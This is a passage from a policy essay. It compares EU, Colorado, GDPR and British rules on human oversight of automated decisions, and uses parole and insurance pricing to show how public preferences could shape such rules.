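The EU's AI Act instead regulates how systems are designed. Under Article 14, providers of high-risk AI must build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard its output and stop it. The Act doesn't require a person to check each decision, except that two people must confirm most matches from systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. These rules were due to apply to uses such as hiring, credit and predictions of reoffending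 from August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Colorado's law is the newest. Legislators passed it in May 2026 to replace an earlier law that never took effect. The Americans who deliberated in October 2025 discussed that earlier law. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) explains that the new version drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the requirements for risk policies and impact assessments, and relies mainly on disclosure. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which federal law may override even this version.

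The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines "meaningful human review" in more detail than most laws. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained, consider the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not default to that output. These requirements are close to what the research recommends, but the statute gives no test for whether a reviewer is defaulting. The attorney general has until January 1, 2027 to write the detailed rules.

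The right to review is narrower than the definition suggests. A business must offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the law exempts fraud prevention and most decisions by hospitals and other health providers. Individuals can't sue under the law, so enforcement depends on the attorney general. The attorney general's department received $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee.

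### A human who decides and a human who is reachable

Under a "human must decide" rule, no refusal takes effect until a person has considered the case. Under a "human must be reachable" rule, the AI decides and a person reviews the decision if someone asks. The GDPR applies the first rule by default and the second when one of its exceptions applies. Britain has moved most decisions to the second rule, and Colorado's law requires only the second. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is between the two, since a person must be able to step in but need not review any particular case.

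Reviewing every refusal can correct far more mistakes than reviewing only appeals. Suppose an AI refuses 1,000 people and 100 of the refusals are wrong. If a fifth of those people appeal, whether or not their refusal was wrong, 20 of the mistakes reach a reviewer. If she spots half of them, 90 people remain wrongly refused. A reviewer who checked all 1,000 files would have less time for each, but she would correct fewer mistakes only if she caught less than one in ten. In practice, people with time, confidence and good English are probably the most likely to appeal.

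Appeals also correct mistakes in only one direction. A prisoner may appeal if the AI wrongly refuses to release him, but he won't if it wrongly releases him, and the person he later harms wasn't told about the decision.

Swiss respondents who chose "AI decision with human oversight" were choosing a system in which a person checks every decision. A right to appeal provides a review only on request, so legislators who cite such surveys to support it are offering less than respondents chose.

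### Four ways to use preferences

A legislature can treat public preferences as a veto and bar AI from making any decision that most people don't want it to make. This suits decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, where almost everyone agrees, but it gives erratic results where opinion is closely divided. About half of Rutgers respondents wanted no AI at all in decisions such as hiring, loans and parole. With shares this close to half, a change in the wording of the question could determine whether a majority veto banned even AI advice.

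Preferences can instead be one consideration alongside accuracy, cost and rights. That is consistent with the objections to following them outright, but officials could claim to have considered public opinion and then ignore it. Requiring them to publish their reasons for departing from it would make that harder.

Keeping humans in control by default, with a review date, respects people's rejection of AI without making it permanent. For example, the law could require a human to decide parole until 2032, when the rule would lapse unless legislators renewed it. Meanwhile, the AI could score every case without the board seeing the results, so that researchers could compare its scores with the board's decisions. The public would learn how well the AI does before it decided any cases, which would avoid the benefits office's problem of manufactured acceptance. The comparison would be incomplete,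 because nobody would learn what prisoners denied parole would have done if released. The review date could also be postponed, as the AI Act's dates were.

Letting individuals choose, as California's right to opt out does, respects people who disagree with the majority. It works best when the consequences fall mainly on the person choosing, as with a savings plan. When the consequences also fall on others, the choice can be used as evidence against the person who makes it. If a prisoner declines the score and asks the board to decide, the board may infer that he expects a bad score and hold that against him. Choice also means little if the human option is slow, expensive or badly staffed.

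### Parole and insurance pricing

The case for letting preferences decide is stronger for parole than for almost any other decision. American polls show strong opposition to AI in parole decisions, and the Norwegians who warmed to it after a day of discussion may still have wanted an official to decide. Consent also matters a great deal when the state is holding someone in prison. A survey of Louisianans about their state's actual rule would be better evidence for changing it than a national poll about AI.

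Returning to the human board system of 2018 to 2024 would help only if members read the files and listened to the prisoner before looking at the score, and they might not. With those conditions, the best rule is that a human must decide, with the score as advice and a review date. A right to appeal would be a poor substitute, because most prisoners have little help in using it and wrongful releases would never reach the reviewer. Existing laws on automated decisions offer few precedents. Colorado's law covers seven areas, but not parole. The GDPR leaves criminal justice to a separate directive, which permits fully automated decisions if national law authorises them and gives the person a right to human intervention.

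Swiss respondents did not put setting insurance premiums among the three least accepted decisions in either year, so there is no clear rejection on which to base a rule. But the majority's acceptance doesn't settle whether AI should set premiums, because better pricing doesn't in itself save money, whereas better triage saves lives. Suppose that 90 of 100 drivers cost an insurer $500 a year each and the other ten cost $1,500. If the insurer can't tell them apart, everyone pays $600. With perfect predictions, 90 people pay $100 less and ten pay $900 more, and the total stays the same unless the higher price makes some of them drive more carefully or give up driving. The 90 would have good reason to approve of the AI, but their approval doesn't show whether it treats the other ten fairly. Laws against discrimination protect that minority better than a poll can.

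Individual choice would not help the ten for long. Safe drivers would choose the AI for its lower prices, the insurer would notice that drivers who asked for a human cost more, and the human's prices would rise to match. Having a person approve every premium would not achieve much either, because she would have no better way of predicting accidents. A person could help a driver whose record wrongly lists a crash, but the driver must be able to reach her and she must have the power to correct the record. The GDPR gives drivers a right to this kind of help when an automated price affects them seriously enough. Colorado's law mostly doesn't, because it treats insurers as complying if they already fall under the state's separate rules on algorithms.
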